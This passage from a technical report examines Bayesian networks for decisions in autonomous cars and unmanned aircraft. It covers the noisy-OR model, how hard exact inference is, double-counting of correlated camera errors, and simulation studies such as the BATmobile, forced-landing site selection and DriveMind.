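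Noisy-OR assumes that each condition can produce the effect on its own, with a probability that doesn't depend on which other conditions are present. Srinivas, in *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (2013), describes each cause as having an inhibitor that blocks it with a fixed probability, and extends the model to quantities with more than two states.

Noisy-OR's independence assumption fails for grip on a winter road. Suppose that water alone makes grip poor with probability 0.3, and that freezing temperatures on a dry road do so with probability 0.1. Noisy-OR gives 0.37 for the two together, but water on a freezing road turns to ice, so the true probability is close to 1. Drury and colleagues consider the independence assumption usually too rigid for complex systems. They let the designer group the parents into blocks, allowing interactions within a block and assuming independence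 only between blocks. With water and freezing temperatures in one block and the other eight parents separate, the table needs twelve numbers, one more than noisy-OR.

In the apple network, the shortcut changed the probabilities little. One symptom with three possible causes needed 18 probabilities, and Henrion compared the pathologist's 18 estimates with a table generated from five numbers. The largest difference was 0.15 and the standard deviation was 0.06. For another symptom, ten numbers gave nearly the same table as 54. Both comparisons were with the pathologist's own estimates, since there were no records to count.

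### Small errors in the numbers

Experts will get some of the probabilities wrong, but an error shrinks as it passes along the arrows. If grip is poor with probability 0.4 in rain and 0.05 in the dry, an error of 0.1 in the probability of rain becomes an error of 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.05) = 0.035 in the probability of poor grip. Each further link multiplies the error by another number below one.

A small error in a probability can become a large error in the result when a network reasons against its arrows, from effects to causes. Henrion gives a case in which the weather history made cold damage in the region 95 percent probable, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist had put the probability of no reports at 0.025 if there was cold damage and at 0.95 if there was none, so the posterior for cold damage was 0.33. If the pathologist had said 0.1 instead of 0.025, the posterior would have been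 0.67. The result is this sensitive when two strong pieces of evidence conflict. The same problem arises in a car if a crowd at a crossing has just got a green signal and the camera detects nobody stepping out. The answer then depends heavily on the probability that the camera misses people, which is hard to measure because it is small.

### How long an exact answer takes

A car cannot use a correct posterior that arrives too late to brake. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that a network can encode any satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of logical conditions. Each variable becomes a node without parents that is true with probability one half. Each condition becomes a child node whose table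 contains only zeros and ones, and a chain of further nodes ends in one that is true only if every condition holds. The probability that this last node is true is above zero exactly when the problem has a solution. A program that did exact inference quickly on every network would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, along with a large class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such program exists, though nobody has proved it.

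Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a probability to within a fixed margin is NP-hard. No fast random-sampling method can be guaranteed to succeed most of the time either, unless such methods can solve all NP problems, which is widely believed to be impossible. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast sampling method for networks in which the probability of a state doesn't differ by too large a factor between the rows of its table. The method's guarantee doesn't cover the braking network, where the probability of a hit is 0 when the pedestrian isn't crossing and up to 0.9 when they are, so the factor is infinite.

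Choosing an action is subject to the same limits. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 2022; first presented in 1988) shows that ordinary inference algorithms can also solve influence diagrams, so faster inference means faster decisions.

All of these results concern algorithms that must work on any network. An engineer has one particular network and can time inference on it before the car goes on the road. If the graph has only one path between any two nodes and no node has many parents, Pearl's single pass of messages is enough. For other graphs, the computation required depends on the treewidth. To find it, one links the parents of each node to one another, drops the arrowheads, and groups the nodes into overlapping clusters that form a tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the grouping that makes that cluster as small as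 possible. Inference has to build a table for each cluster, with an entry for every combination of its members' states.

With the car's action fixed, the braking network divides into three clusters: weather, intention and report; weather, intention and grip; and intention, grip and hit. Its treewidth is 2. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) explains that the standard algorithm's running time is exponential only in the treewidth and otherwise proportional to the size of the network. Thirty yes-or-no nodes with a treewidth of 2 need about 240 table entries, while a single table of all their combinations would have over a billion.

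Kwisthout and colleagues also proved a converse, that no algorithm can handle every network of large treewidth in a reasonable time unless satisfiability problems are much easier than researchers think. Exact methods probably also need memory that grows exponentially with treewidth, which matters for a computer that has to fit in a small drone. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) derives this memory requirement from a recent conjecture.

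Network builders usually follow the rule of thumb of giving every node few parents, which helps but isn't sufficient. Some of the risk-assessment methods that Iberraken and Adouane survey divide the road into a grid of cells, each either free or occupied. If every cell depended on its left-hand neighbour and the one above it, no node would have more than two parents, but a 20-by-20 grid would have a treewidth of at least 20, and its largest table would have over two million entries. A 40-by-40 grid's largest table would have about two trillion.

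Noisy-OR doesn't automatically make inference faster either. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013) notes that if the software expands its few parameters into the full probability table, inference is as slow as before. To speed up inference, the software has to use the causal independence directly.

Inference takes more computation when the network also models change over time. Ten road users with four possible intentions each have 1,048,576 joint combinations of intentions. If the road users react to one another, a dynamic Bayesian network can't track each one separately without losing accuracy. Iberraken and Adouane identify heavy computation as the main drawback of prediction methods that include these interactions, most of which are dynamic Bayesian networks.

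### Counting the same evidence twice

A wrong graph is more dangerous than a slow one, because the answer arrives on time and looks normal. One such error is to treat two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a cause, like the fog that blinds a camera and a radar together. Take the pedestrian again, in rain, at a quieter kerb where one person in twenty steps out. With the camera's error rates for rain, one report gives

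0.05 × 0.7 / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.035 / 0.13 = 0.27

With the same penalties as before, the car should slow down. Now a second camera behind the same windscreen also reports "stepping out". A network in which the two reports are independent given the weather and the pedestrian's intention squares both rates:

0.05 × 0.49 / (0.05 × 0.49 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0245 / 0.034 = 0.72

This is far above the threshold of 0.40 for an emergency stop in rain. But suppose most false alarms in rain come from reflections in the wet road that look like a person stepping off the kerb. Such a reflection is present a tenth of the time and triggers each camera with probability 0.7, as often as a real pedestrian would. Without it, a camera raises a false alarm only once in 30 cases. Each camera's false-alarm rate is still 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 / 30 = 0.1, so testing either camera alone would not reveal the problem.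 But because the same reflection can trigger both cameras, they raise a false alarm together in 5 percent of cases, instead of the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent.

Adding the reflection as a node with arrows to both reports fixes the problem. The posterior after two reports is then 0.0245 / (0.0245 + 0.95 × 0.05), or 0.34.

| Evidence in rain | Probability of stepping out | Expected cost of slowing down | Expected cost of an emergency stop |
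|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.27 | **13.4** | 17.6 |
| Two reports, treated as independent | 0.72 | 34.1 | **23.5** |
| Two reports, with a node for the reflection | 0.34 | **16.7** | 18.5 |

In the corrected network, adding more cameras of this kind never raises the probability above 0.345, because a reflection could still explain the detections however many cameras agree. The uncorrected network would give 0.99 with four agreeing cameras. A sensor that reflections don't affect, such as a radar, helps more than any number of extra cameras. If the radar had the same two error rates as the camera and its errors were unrelated to the camera's, the 0.72 would be correct.

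Successive frames from one camera cause the same problem. An engineer can check for it by measuring how often two sources are wrong at the same moment and comparing that rate with the product of their separate error rates.

Experts make the same mistake. In the apple network, the pathologist first made records of cold spells without snow the direct cause of both cold damage in the orchard and reports of damage in the region. The pathologist later realised that the damage and the reports were related even when the weather records were known, because both depended on actual cold stress across the region, which nobody had observed directly. Adding cold stress as a hidden node made them conditionally independent. Henrion, following Pearl, treats a failure of conditional independence as a useful sign that a variable is missing.

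### Events with no state in the network

A node divides all its probability among the states its designer listed, even when the true state is not one of them. Suppose a node for the object ahead has two states, pedestrian and cyclist, with equal prior probability, and the object is a mattress. If the sensors produce a reading that occurs once in 1,000 times with pedestrians and once in 10,000 with cyclists, the posterior for a pedestrian is 0.91. The reading was very unlikely under both states, but the posterior doesn't show this because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the evidence.

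An engineer can keep the total, here about one in 1,800, and raise an alarm when it is unusually low. But any detailed sensor reading is improbable, so the total is informative only when compared with its usual values.

The designer can also add a state for "something else". Suppose it has a prior of 0.01 and would produce such a reading 5 percent of the time. Its posterior is then 0.48, which is enough to justify caution. At 0.5 percent, the posterior would be only 0.08, and nobody can measure how often an unknown kind of object produces a given reading. The designer also has to decide how bad it would be to hit such an object. The base rate in noisy-OR similarly accounts for unlisted causes, and Henrion recommends it because a network "is never complete".

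Giving a state a prior of exactly 0 has the same effect as leaving it out of the model. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, so the state's probability stays at zero even after a thousand reports. With a prior of 0.01 for the pedestrian stepping out, two independent dry-weather reports would raise the probability to 0.95.

### One choice or a sequence

The guarantee about expected utility covers a single choice, but a driver usually gets another a moment later and may act now mainly to find out more. Consider the car behind the lorry again, with a 0.95 probability that the gap in the oncoming traffic is long enough. Pulling out had an expected utility of −49 and staying behind 0. Suppose the car can also edge towards the centre line to look, which reduces utility by 0.1. If looking always shows whether the gap is long enough, the car will pass in 95 cases out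 of 100 and drop back in the other five, and the expected utility is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. If a short gap is mistaken for a long one one time in 100, the expected utility falls to 0.35. If that happens one time in 50, staying behind is better than passing even when the gap looks long enough, so edging out only loses 0.1. In an influence diagram that scored each action only by its immediate result, looking would always rank below staying behind.

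A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes these later choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each observation given the state, and a reward for each step. The vehicle can't observe the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state. After an action a and an observation o, the belief in each next state s′ is proportional to

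P(o | s′) × sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) × belief(s)

The pedestrian example followed the same two steps, carrying the belief forward in time and then updating it with the camera's report. Solving a POMDP gives a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each belief so as to maximise the expected total reward over all future steps.

Planning takes a great deal of computation because a plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of observations. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and about 600 trillion for five. Good algorithms avoid examining most of them, but Iberraken and Adouane report that the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. Some methods work out the best action in advance for every belief that could arise, which is feasible only for small problems. Aircraft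 collision avoidance is small enough, and engineers have computed its logic beforehand by dynamic programming. Online methods look for a good action only for the current belief. In one lane-change system in the survey, separate networks first assess whether changing lanes is possible and whether it would help, and the online POMDP then uses only those two results.

A dynamic Bayesian network can serve as the model inside such a planner. For ten yes-or-no quantities, a full table of transitions between joint states would need over a million probabilities for each action, while a dynamic network with at most three parents per node needs at most 80. Iberraken and Adouane describe a planner for sequences of lane changes that takes its transition probabilities from a dynamic network of how vehicles influence one another. The planner treats the current state as known and recalculates its policy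 for every new traffic situation, and they question whether this recalculation is fast enough for real driving. The compact model saves storage, but a belief about ten linked quantities still needs up to 1,024 numbers, and the number of possible plans is unchanged.

### Neural modules instead of tables

*Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Briglia and Mariani, October 2026) proposes a way to ease some of these limits. It keeps the graph and the product rule but lets each node use whatever module suits it. The module can be an ordinary table, a simple formula, a trained neural network or a method that looks up similar cases in the data. Every module takes in many combinations of the parents' values at once and returns a full probability distribution for each, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases together.

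The neural modules help most with continuous quantities. A pedestrian who may either stop at the kerb or keep walking will be in one of two places two seconds from now. The standard formula for continuous nodes assumes a single bell curve, and would give the highest probability to the empty stretch between those two places. On artificial networks with such irregular distributions, the neural modules had between a third and 60 percent of the error of the standard formula. The standard formula did no better with 65,536 training examples than with 4,096. The neural modules were slow to train, however, and exceeded the 20-minute limit on networks of 500 nodes.

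The second gain is speed when answering many questions at once. On networks of 50 nodes, answering 1,024 questions in one batch took as little as 0.05 milliseconds per question with approximate inference, over 200 times faster than asking them singly. For a single question about continuous quantities, the classical software took 2.6 milliseconds and the new software took 12. The new software is therefore better suited to a planner that compares hundreds of candidate manoeuvres than to a system that asks one question at a time.

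For networks of discrete quantities, Briglia and Mariani still used tables. Exact inference was as accurate as the classical software on artificial networks, but it remains exponential in treewidth. The graphics processor made it about a hundred times faster at 1,000 nodes, but ran out of memory on two of five networks at 10,000 nodes. No node in the artificial networks had more than four parents, so the experiments show little about the node with ten parents.

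Briglia and Mariani's method assumes that the graph is given and correct, and that every training example includes every quantity. A neural module trained on two cameras would therefore repeat the double counting if the graph lacked the reflection node, and it can't learn a state that nobody listed. A trained network is also harder to inspect than a table. Briglia and Mariani haven't yet tested the method on a task in which an agent has to make decisions.

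## Simulation experiments with cars and aircraft

Engineers who build a Bayesian network to choose a manoeuvre or a landing site usually try it in a simulator first. A wrong decision there hurts nobody, and they can run the same situation again with a different network. Unlike recorded traffic, simulated traffic can also respond to the vehicle's actions.

### The BATmobile

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a simulated car called the BATmobile, short for Bayesian Automated Taxi. *The BATmobile* (Forbes, Huang and colleagues, 1995) presented it as a way to handle sensor noise, sensor failure and the uncertain behaviour of other drivers within one theory. *Probability-Based Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving* (Niehaus and Stengel, 1991) had already described a simulated guidance system that predicted how traffic would probably develop,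 but that system used rules for high-level planning. The Berkeley group wanted probabilities and utilities to govern high-level decisions too.

In *Decision-Theoretic Reasoning for Traffic Monitoring and Vehicle Control* (Wellman and Russell, 1995), the car tracked traffic by running a separate dynamic Bayesian network for each vehicle its sensors detected. Each network had nodes for the vehicle's position and speed, for the sensor readings of both, and for the driver's intentions, such as changing lanes or slowing down. Like these networks, the Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, updates its previous estimate with each new reading, but it always represents the estimate as a bell curve. If a vehicle is heading for debris on the road, the network can predict that it will swerve left or right rather than go straight on, whereas a bell curve would peak at the debris.

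With a separate network for each vehicle, the software does not have to track every combination of the vehicles' intentions. But vehicles affect one another, so each network also had nodes such as "front clear" and "speed difference from the vehicle in front". A preliminary program used the sensor data to work out which vehicle was in front of which, then set those nodes. It treated the vehicles' relative positions as certain, ignoring any doubt about whether there was a vehicle in front.

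The demonstration also fell short of the theory in how it chose actions. Wellman and Russell write that a simple decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an action, made the choices. So the networks supplied the beliefs, but the car didn't compare the expected utilities of its options. The simulated car coped with a variety of difficult traffic situations, and the networks ran in real time on an ordinary Pentium-class processor. Wellman and Russell describe this success but give no collision rates, so it is hard to say how well the BATmobile drove. A follow-up project, *Feasibility Study Of Fully Autonomous Vehicles Using Decision-theoretic Control*, developed methods for learning how to act from rewards and penalties.

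The joint project with the University of Michigan also produced a network that infers another driver's plan. In one example, a car is in the middle of three lanes, and the car behind it moves into the right lane. The second driver may be about to pass on the right or may just want a slower lane. The network gives a probability of 0.64 to a simple lane change and 0.35 to a pass, because American drivers usually pass on the left. The probability of a pass rises to 0.53 if a third car is blocking the left lane, and to 0.61 if the other spaces around the second car are known to be clear. The researchers filled in the network's probability tables themselves and assumed perfect sensors, so the results show that the network's inferences are sensible, but not that 61 percent of such drivers would pass.

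*Probabilistic Models of Driver Behavior* (Oza) describes traffic in the project's simulator. On a four-lane highway, slow vehicles occupy the three right-hand lanes at 4 to 6 metres per second. Faster vehicles come up behind them and have to weave through or crowd into the left lane. Each simulated car measures everything within 100 metres without error ten times a second and uses a hand-written decision tree to choose its action. If the car in front is dangerously close, it brakes hard. Otherwise it may keep to its lane, move to a faster one, or occasionally change lanes to mimic a bored driver. Reaction time, preferred speed and following distance vary between drivers but stay fixed for each driver.

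Oza used this traffic to test whether dynamic Bayesian networks could learn to predict drivers, and first calculated an upper limit on how well any network could do. The decision tree that produced the simulated drivers' behaviour, with full access to each driver's state, assigned an average probability of about 74 percent to the actions they took. A method that used only the frequency of each action assigned about 25 percent. Nobody can calculate such a limit for human drivers, because the process that produces their actions is unknown.

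### Assessing risk before choosing a manoeuvre

Later Bayesian networks for highway driving include the decision itself. Iberraken, Adouane and Dieumet (2018), in *Multi-level Bayesian decision-making for safe and flexible autonomous navigation in highway environment*, use two levels, the first to assess risk and the second to choose a manoeuvre based on that assessment. Ordinary formulas plan the path and steer the car, so the network only decides whether to change lanes. Their second paper from that year, *Safe Autonomous Overtaking Maneuver based on Inter-Vehicular Distance Prediction*, applies the approach to overtaking and also predicts the distances between the vehicles.

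A two-level design is easier to build and check than one large network, but it matters what the first level passes to the second. Suppose a car wants to move left to pass a lorry, and another car is 60 metres behind in the left lane. The radar measures a closing speed of 6 metres per second, so the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, is 10 seconds. There is a 10 percent chance that the closing speed is really 12 metres per second, which would leave only 5 seconds. If the chance of a dangerous conflict is 1 percent with 10 seconds to spare and 30 percent with 5, the overall risk is

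0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039

Suppose a conflict has a loss of 100 and staying behind the lorry has a loss of 2. Moving left has an expected loss of 3.9, so the car should stay behind the lorry. But if the first level reports only the most probable situation, "10 seconds to spare", the second level calculates a loss of 1 and the car pulls out. The levels have to exchange probabilities because a label such as "low risk" leaves out the unlikely case that causes most of the danger.

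*Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes a network for lane changes that computes lateral evidence (signs of sideways movement), lateral safety (safety to the side) and longitudinal safety (safety along the lane) as intermediate results. The inputs are vehicle positions, sideways speeds, relative distance and time to collision. Distance is needed as well as time to collision because two cars travelling a metre apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision.

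In simulation, this network reduced crashes more than conventional methods did, especially in critical high-speed situations. At low speed it was only competitive with them. This may be because the network helps mainly by recognising lane changes early. Half a second of extra warning gives a car 18 more metres to respond at 130 km/h but only 4 more at 30 km/h, where a car that reacts late can often still stop.

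### A speed sign and a lost satellite signal

Networks for other driving decisions have had even simpler tests. Gautam and colleagues adapted an earlier design for two cars driving in convoy, in which roadside equipment certified the speed limit. The new version instead reads the speed sign with a neural classifier, and its Bayesian network takes the classifier's uncertainty as evidence. The classifier was trained on 39,209 pictures of German traffic signs and correctly identified at least 90 percent of the 12,630 test pictures. To measure uncertainty, the software runs the classifier repeatedly on the same picture, switching off a random fifth of its units each time, and checks how much the answers vary.

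The network computes the probability of six states, each with its own action. In five of them, the car continues driving, slows down for one of several reasons, or brakes to a stop. In the sixth, it falls back to simpler cruise control because it can't verify its distance or the speed limit. In the first four test cases, the engineers set the certainty of the speed limit to 100 percent. In one of these, a following car doing 55 mph in a 50 mph zone had to slow down. In all four, the network gave a probability of 100 percent to the state that the hand-written safety rules prescribe.

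This usefully checks that the engineers copied the rules into the probability tables correctly, but any other result would have been surprising. The tests weren't closed-loop, because no simulated car moved in response to the network's advice. The distances were also unrealistic. The safe distance was 4 metres, which a car at 55 mph covers in 0.16 seconds, and the allowed error in measuring it was 2 metres.

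Díaz de León Torres and colleagues also review a network by Li and others (2016) that was meant to detect when a car could no longer navigate safely. In a simulated 100-second drive through a city, the car lost its satellite signal from the 20th to the 60th second. The computed risk rose during that time, and the network raised an alarm. The reviewers point out that the network does not yet include what the car should do next or a way to weigh the consequences.

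### Choosing a field with a dead engine

In *Landing site selection during UAS forced landings using decision making Bayesian networks* (2016), Coombes, Chen and Render of Loughborough University in England designed a network that ranks fields where an unmanned aircraft could land after its engine fails. The network considers the danger to people on the ground, whether the aircraft can reach the field, and the probability of landing safely. The engineers intended the criteria to have that order of importance.

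The first two inputs are whether people are "far" or "close" and whether the field is at close, medium or marginal range, or out of range. The range depends on how much farther the aircraft could glide after reaching the field. In *Landing Site Reachability in a Forced Landing of Unmanned Aircraft in Wind*, Coombes, Chen and Render calculate this distance from the path that loses the least height in a steady, uniform wind.

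The third criterion takes up most of the network. Pilots of light aircraft learn a checklist for judging a field that covers wind, obstacles, size, shape, slope and surface. Most of these became nodes, though slope has no node of its own. Other nodes record whether there is room to land short or long and how many other fields are within reach. A single table conditioned on all seven inputs would need 6,144 rows, so the engineers added five hidden nodes that combine a few inputs each. One combines the field's spare length with the wind, because a headwind shortens the landing. The hidden nodes reduce the number of rows to 96.

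A last table gives the suitability of a field for every combination of the three criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1. It amounts to a simple sum. A field starts with 1 and loses 0.4375 if people are close, 0.375 if the landing ends in a crash, 0.0625 for medium range and 0.1875 for marginal range. A field that is out of range scores 0 whatever its other qualities. Averaged over the probability of a crash, the suitability is an expected utility:

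suitability = 1 − (people close: 0.4375) − (range: 0, 0.0625 or 0.1875) − 0.375 × P(crash)

In the one scenario that Coombes and colleagues report, a Cessna 182, a four-seat propeller plane, is climbing away from Nottingham aerodrome when its engine fails at 400 metres. The wind is 10 metres per second from the west, and the software has data on fourteen fields. It picks site 13, a grass field. The suitability scores also reveal the crash probability that the network calculated for each field, because everything else in the sum is known. These are some of the fields:

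| Site | People | Range | Surface | Suitability | Implied P(crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Far | Medium | Grass | **0.770** | 0.45 |
| 1 | Far | Marginal | Tarmac | 0.721 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Far | Marginal | Tarmac | 0.708 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Far | Marginal | Very hazardous | 0.646 | 0.44 |
| 9 | Far | Marginal | Grass, too short to land | 0.438 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Close | Medium | Grass | 0.366 | 0.36 |

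Four fields were out of range and scored 0. Sites 4 to 7 lost because people were nearby. The two tarmac sites, probably runways, had much lower crash probabilities than site 13, but they were at the edge of the aircraft's range, and the extra 0.125 deducted for this outweighed their advantage. If the deduction for marginal range had been below 0.139 instead of 0.1875, the network would have sent the Cessna to site 1.

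Site 8 had a better headwind and more spare length than site 13, but it ranked second because the software gave only a 70 percent probability that it had few obstacles. If the aircraft flew close enough to confirm that site 8 was clear, site 8 would become the best choice. A Bayesian network is attractive here because, unlike a plain checklist, it can account for the probability that a site is clear.

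Coombes and colleagues calculated the ranking in two ways and report that both led to the same decision, but one of their columns gives site 8 a suitability of 0.783, above site 13's 0.770. The 0.783 probably assumes that site 8 is clear of obstacles. In that case, site 13 still ranks higher as long as obstacles would reduce site 8's suitability to below 0.74.

One of the two methods calculates the suitability of each field in turn, as Serrano's 2006 network for a spacecraft choosing a landing site during its descent did. The other sets the suitability node to "suitable" and asks which field is the most probable explanation. By Bayes' rule,

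P(field | suitable) = P(suitable | field) × P(field) / P(suitable)

If every field has the same prior, both methods must rank the fields in the same order. The second method needs only one round of inference for all the fields, and it ran four times a second on a desktop processor, compared with once a second for the first. A lander comparing hundreds of patches of ground would gain more from the second method than a Cessna choosing among fourteen fields.

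The scenario exposes a more serious problem in the utilities. Coombes and colleagues write that danger to people on the ground should count for much more than the aircraft, because an unmanned aircraft is cheap compared with a life. Yet their table deducts 0.4375 for having people close by and almost as much, 0.375, for a crash. The network would choose a field beside people at medium range over an empty field at marginal range where a crash is certain, if the chance of a crash beside the people were below one in six. The test aircraft was also a Cessna, which has people on board, and for them a field with a 45 percent chance of a crash would be a strange choice over a runway with a 24 percent chance.

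The 45 percent probably shouldn't be taken literally. The network gives almost the same crash probability to site 3, which has a "very hazardous" surface, as to the good grass of site 13. A chain of two-state nodes with probabilities set by judgement can rank sites sensibly without giving realistic crash probabilities. The study reports no simulated landings on the competing fields, so it doesn't show how realistic the probabilities are. Flying the same simulated emergency to each field a few hundred times and counting the crashes would test them. Coombes and colleagues planned to generate a large number of random scenarios next.

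They also had to stop the aircraft from switching between fields too often. As it descends, a small change in glide distance can move a field from "medium" to "marginal" and make another one look better, and an aircraft that keeps turning between two fields may reach neither. They therefore allow a new decision only when something other than the range changes, such as the obstacles at a field. Taken literally, this rule would keep the aircraft heading for a field even if a stronger wind than expected had put it out of range, so a better rule would make an exception for that case.

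### Sharing out a search

Guo and others (2012) built the network that divides a search area among three drones and uses its prior when a camera angle is missing. For example, suppose all three fly at the same speed and height, two have cameras with a 60-degree field of view, and the third camera's field of view is equally likely to be 40 or 60 degrees. Dividing the area in proportion to the average width of ground each camera covers gives the third drone 29 percent. If its camera has a 40-degree field of view, the search takes 21 percent longer than with the ideal division, compared with 39 percent longer if each drone gets a third of the area. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, equal shares are ideal and using the prior makes the search take 7 percent longer. With a badly wrong prior, the search could take longer than with equal shares.

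### Learned drivers that keep several explanations

Simulated tests of Bayesian networks are hard to compare because nearly every group built its own scenario. By contrast, groups that work on learned drivers, in which neural networks do most or all of the work from sensors to planned path, now share closed-loop benchmarks. Iberraken and Adouane report NVIDIA's argument that training the whole system together optimises the driving itself, whereas tuning each module separately may optimise the wrong thing. They object that the safety of learned drivers is difficult to guarantee because nobody can see why they act as they do.

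*DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) brings the two traditions closer together with a learned driver that keeps several explanations of a scene and updates their weights as new camera frames arrive. If a cyclist waits near a crossing, one explanation might be that the cyclist will ride out and another that they will stay. Most earlier drivers based on language models choose one explanation in each frame and discard it in the next. A wrong guess can then lead to an action that makes the scene harder to interpret.

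DriveMind's method comes from the particle filter, an algorithm that tracks a changing situation with a limited set of guesses. A large model that handles images and text first rewrites each explanation to fit the new frame. It then rates from 1 to 10 how well each one matches what it sees, and the software rescales this to a score s between 0 and 1. The new weight is

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(s / β)

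where β is a constant that determines how strongly the scores count. When one explanation has gathered nearly all the weight, the software draws a fresh set and has the model replace near-duplicates with different explanations. The BATmobile project had used a close relative of this algorithm in 1995, under the name "survival of the fittest" sampling, to speed up inference in its dynamic Bayesian networks.

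The formula looks like Bayes' rule, with exp(s / β) in place of the probability of the observation given the state. But DriveMind's belief is a handful of sentences, whereas a Bayesian network has a fixed list of states and a probability for each. Using sentences has an advantage, since a language model can write that there is a mattress on the road even if no designer listed mattresses.

The disadvantage is that the weights aren't probabilities of anything in particular. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe them as relative support. Sentences such as "the cyclist is crossing" and "the cyclist is moving towards the left lane" can both be true, but they would still have to share the weight. A designer also can't compare a weight of 0.4 with a threshold calculated from the losses assigned to a collision and an emergency stop.

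DriveMind can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that β is 0.2 and that two explanations start with equal weights and score 0.8 and 0.6. Each update multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7. DriveMind updates its explanations about twice a second, so after a second and a half the first has 95 percent of the weight, even if the scene hasn't changed and the model has only repeated its scores. In three of the four scenes that Shi and colleagues plot, the leading weight rises towards 100 percent, but it is unclear from the plots how much of that rise comes from new evidence.

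The belief affects the driving indirectly. The software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, averages the lists according to the weights, and passes the result to a second neural network that plans the path ten times a second. DriveMind can also report a readable probability for each manoeuvre, such as 0.78 for slowing down and 0.22 for stopping in one example with a cyclist. But Shi and colleagues use these figures only for analysis, and the path doesn't depend on them, so an engineer couldn't use them to trace a bad decision, as they could with the crash probabilities of the Nottingham fields.

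Shi and colleagues tested DriveMind on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA, each about 150 metres long and containing a difficult situation. The most informative comparison is with a version of DriveMind that uses a single explanation and no memory, because it isolates the effect of the belief.

| | Single explanation | Weighted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score (out of 100) | 68.5 | 81.4 |
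| Routes completed successfully | 41% | 54% |
| Success when overtaking | 58% | 91% |
| Success when giving way | 30% | 70% |
| Efficiency (higher is better) | 135 | 115 |

The gain in successful routes was 28 of the 220, which is too many to be luck. It was largest where the driver has to work out what others intend, such as at junctions without signals and when meeting oncoming traffic. This supports the idea behind the BATmobile and its successors that tracking several possible intentions over time helps a car to drive. The giving-way result is less certain because every system's score there is a multiple of ten, which suggests that the test used about ten routes. DriveMind also became less efficient, so part of its better record may come from driving more slowly.

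This test compared DriveMind only with learned drivers. The best of them, ReCogDrive, had a driving score of 71.4. Shi and colleagues mention older planners that track beliefs over a fixed list of states, and argue that such lists leave out rare situations, but they didn't run any of these planners on the benchmark. None of the Bayesian-network studies included a learned driver. There seems to be no published test that compares a Bayesian network with a learned driver on the same routes.

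Such a test would be feasible but easy to get wrong. A Bayesian network needs a list of objects, and if CARLA supplied their exact positions, the network would avoid all the perception mistakes that a learned driver makes with camera images. For a fair comparison, both would have to work from the same cameras, with a neural detector supplying the network's evidence. The network's designers would also need to fill in probability tables for every kind of situation in the benchmark, and the work involved may be the main reason nobody has tried.

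### When the simulator and the network agree too well

If a network shares the assumptions that a simulator's builders made about the world, a good result in the simulator is weak evidence about real traffic. Oza ran an explicit example of this before using the simulated highway. Oza filled in the tables of three networks by intuition, had the networks generate sequences of driving, and tested whether a learning program could recover tables that predicted as well as the originals. After 10,000 sequences, the learned tables predicted nearly as well. Oza presented this only as a check on the learning program, and it is a sound one. Other simulation experiments may amount to the same check without being presented as one.

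The example of two cameras behind one windscreen shows how this can happen. The network without a node for reflections was far too confident when both cameras reported a pedestrian stepping out. But its figure of 0.72 would be correct in a simulator that draws each sensor's errors independently, so the faulty network would pass every test. The engineers would find the error only if they simulated reflections, and if they had thought of reflections, they would have included them in the network too.

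The same applies to simulated drivers. Drivers that follow a decision tree never wave each other through, misjudge a gap because they are tired or respond to an unusually hesitant autonomous car, unless somebody has programmed them to. The Cessna's range calculation assumes a steady wind, so a simulation without gusts can't show how much error that assumption causes.

Simulation is better suited to comparing two versions of one system, as Shi and colleagues did, because many of the simulator's errors affect both versions equally. It gives much weaker evidence of how often a system will fail, partly because the studies include too few runs. The car deciding whether to overtake a lorry should pull out only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure that the gap is long enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that such decisions go wrong less than once in 1,000 times, engineers would need about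 3,000 simulated overtakes without a failure. Bench2Drive has 220 routes covering all situations, and the forced-landing study reports one engine failure.

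## Tests on recorded traffic and in real vehicles

Recorded traffic contains behaviour nobody programmed, such as a driver hesitating or misjudging a gap, so it avoids the main weakness of simulation. But a recording can't respond to what a vehicle does. Suppose a recording shows a car that stayed behind a lorry for ten seconds, and a network recommends pulling out after four seconds. Nobody can tell whether that was a good decision, because the recording doesn't show whether the oncoming driver would have slowed down.

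Predictions are easier to check than decisions. If the network predicts four seconds into a recording that a car in the next lane will cut in, an engineer only has to play the rest to see whether it does. That is probably why most tests of Bayesian networks on real traffic are tests of prediction.

A network can also run in a moving car on live sensor data while a person drives. This tests whether the software can process the data as fast as it arrives and handle sensor noise. But the network's mistakes don't affect how the car is driven, so this is still a test of prediction. To test the network's decisions, the vehicle or its driver must act on its output.

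### Recognising a lane change early

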